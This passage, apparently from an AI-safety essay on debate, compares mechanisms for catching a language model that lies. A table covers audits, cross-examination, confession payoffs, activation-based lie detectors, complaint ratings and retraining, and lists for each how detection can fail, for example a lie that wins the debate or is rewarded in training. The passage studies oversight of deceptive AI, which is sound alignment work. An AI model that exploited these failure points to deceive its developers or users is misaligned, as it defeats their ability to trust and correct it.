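Audits and customer complaints work only if someone eventually learns the truth. Cross-examination, admissions and lie detectors don't always need that, because they are used to find contradictions or what the model itself treats as true. They are therefore better suited to the questions debate is meant for, although developers still need questions with known answers to train a lie detector or to check whether a model's admissions are honest.

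| Measure | Human counterpart | Who detects the lie | Who punishes it | If detection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Perjury prosecution | An auditor who knows the truth | The developer, through a fine | The liar keeps what the lie gained |
| Cross-examination | Cross-examination of witnesses | The opposing debater | The judge, through the verdict | The lie may win the debate |
| Demski's payoffs | Leniency for prompt confession | The opposing debater | The scoring rule, which takes 2 points | The liar gains a point |
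| Confessions | Duty to correct false statements | The model itself | Nobody punishes the lie, but a false report earns less | The lie stays hidden and the false report may earn a reward |
| Lie detectors | None in court | A program that reads the model's internal activity | The developer, through lower training scores | Training rewards the lie |
| Complaint-based ratings | Reputation | Misled customers | The platform, through lower ratings and sales | The merchant keeps its rating and sales |
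| Retraining in deployment | Bar discipline | Further debates about the model's work | The developer, through a training update | Retraining may reinforce the lie |
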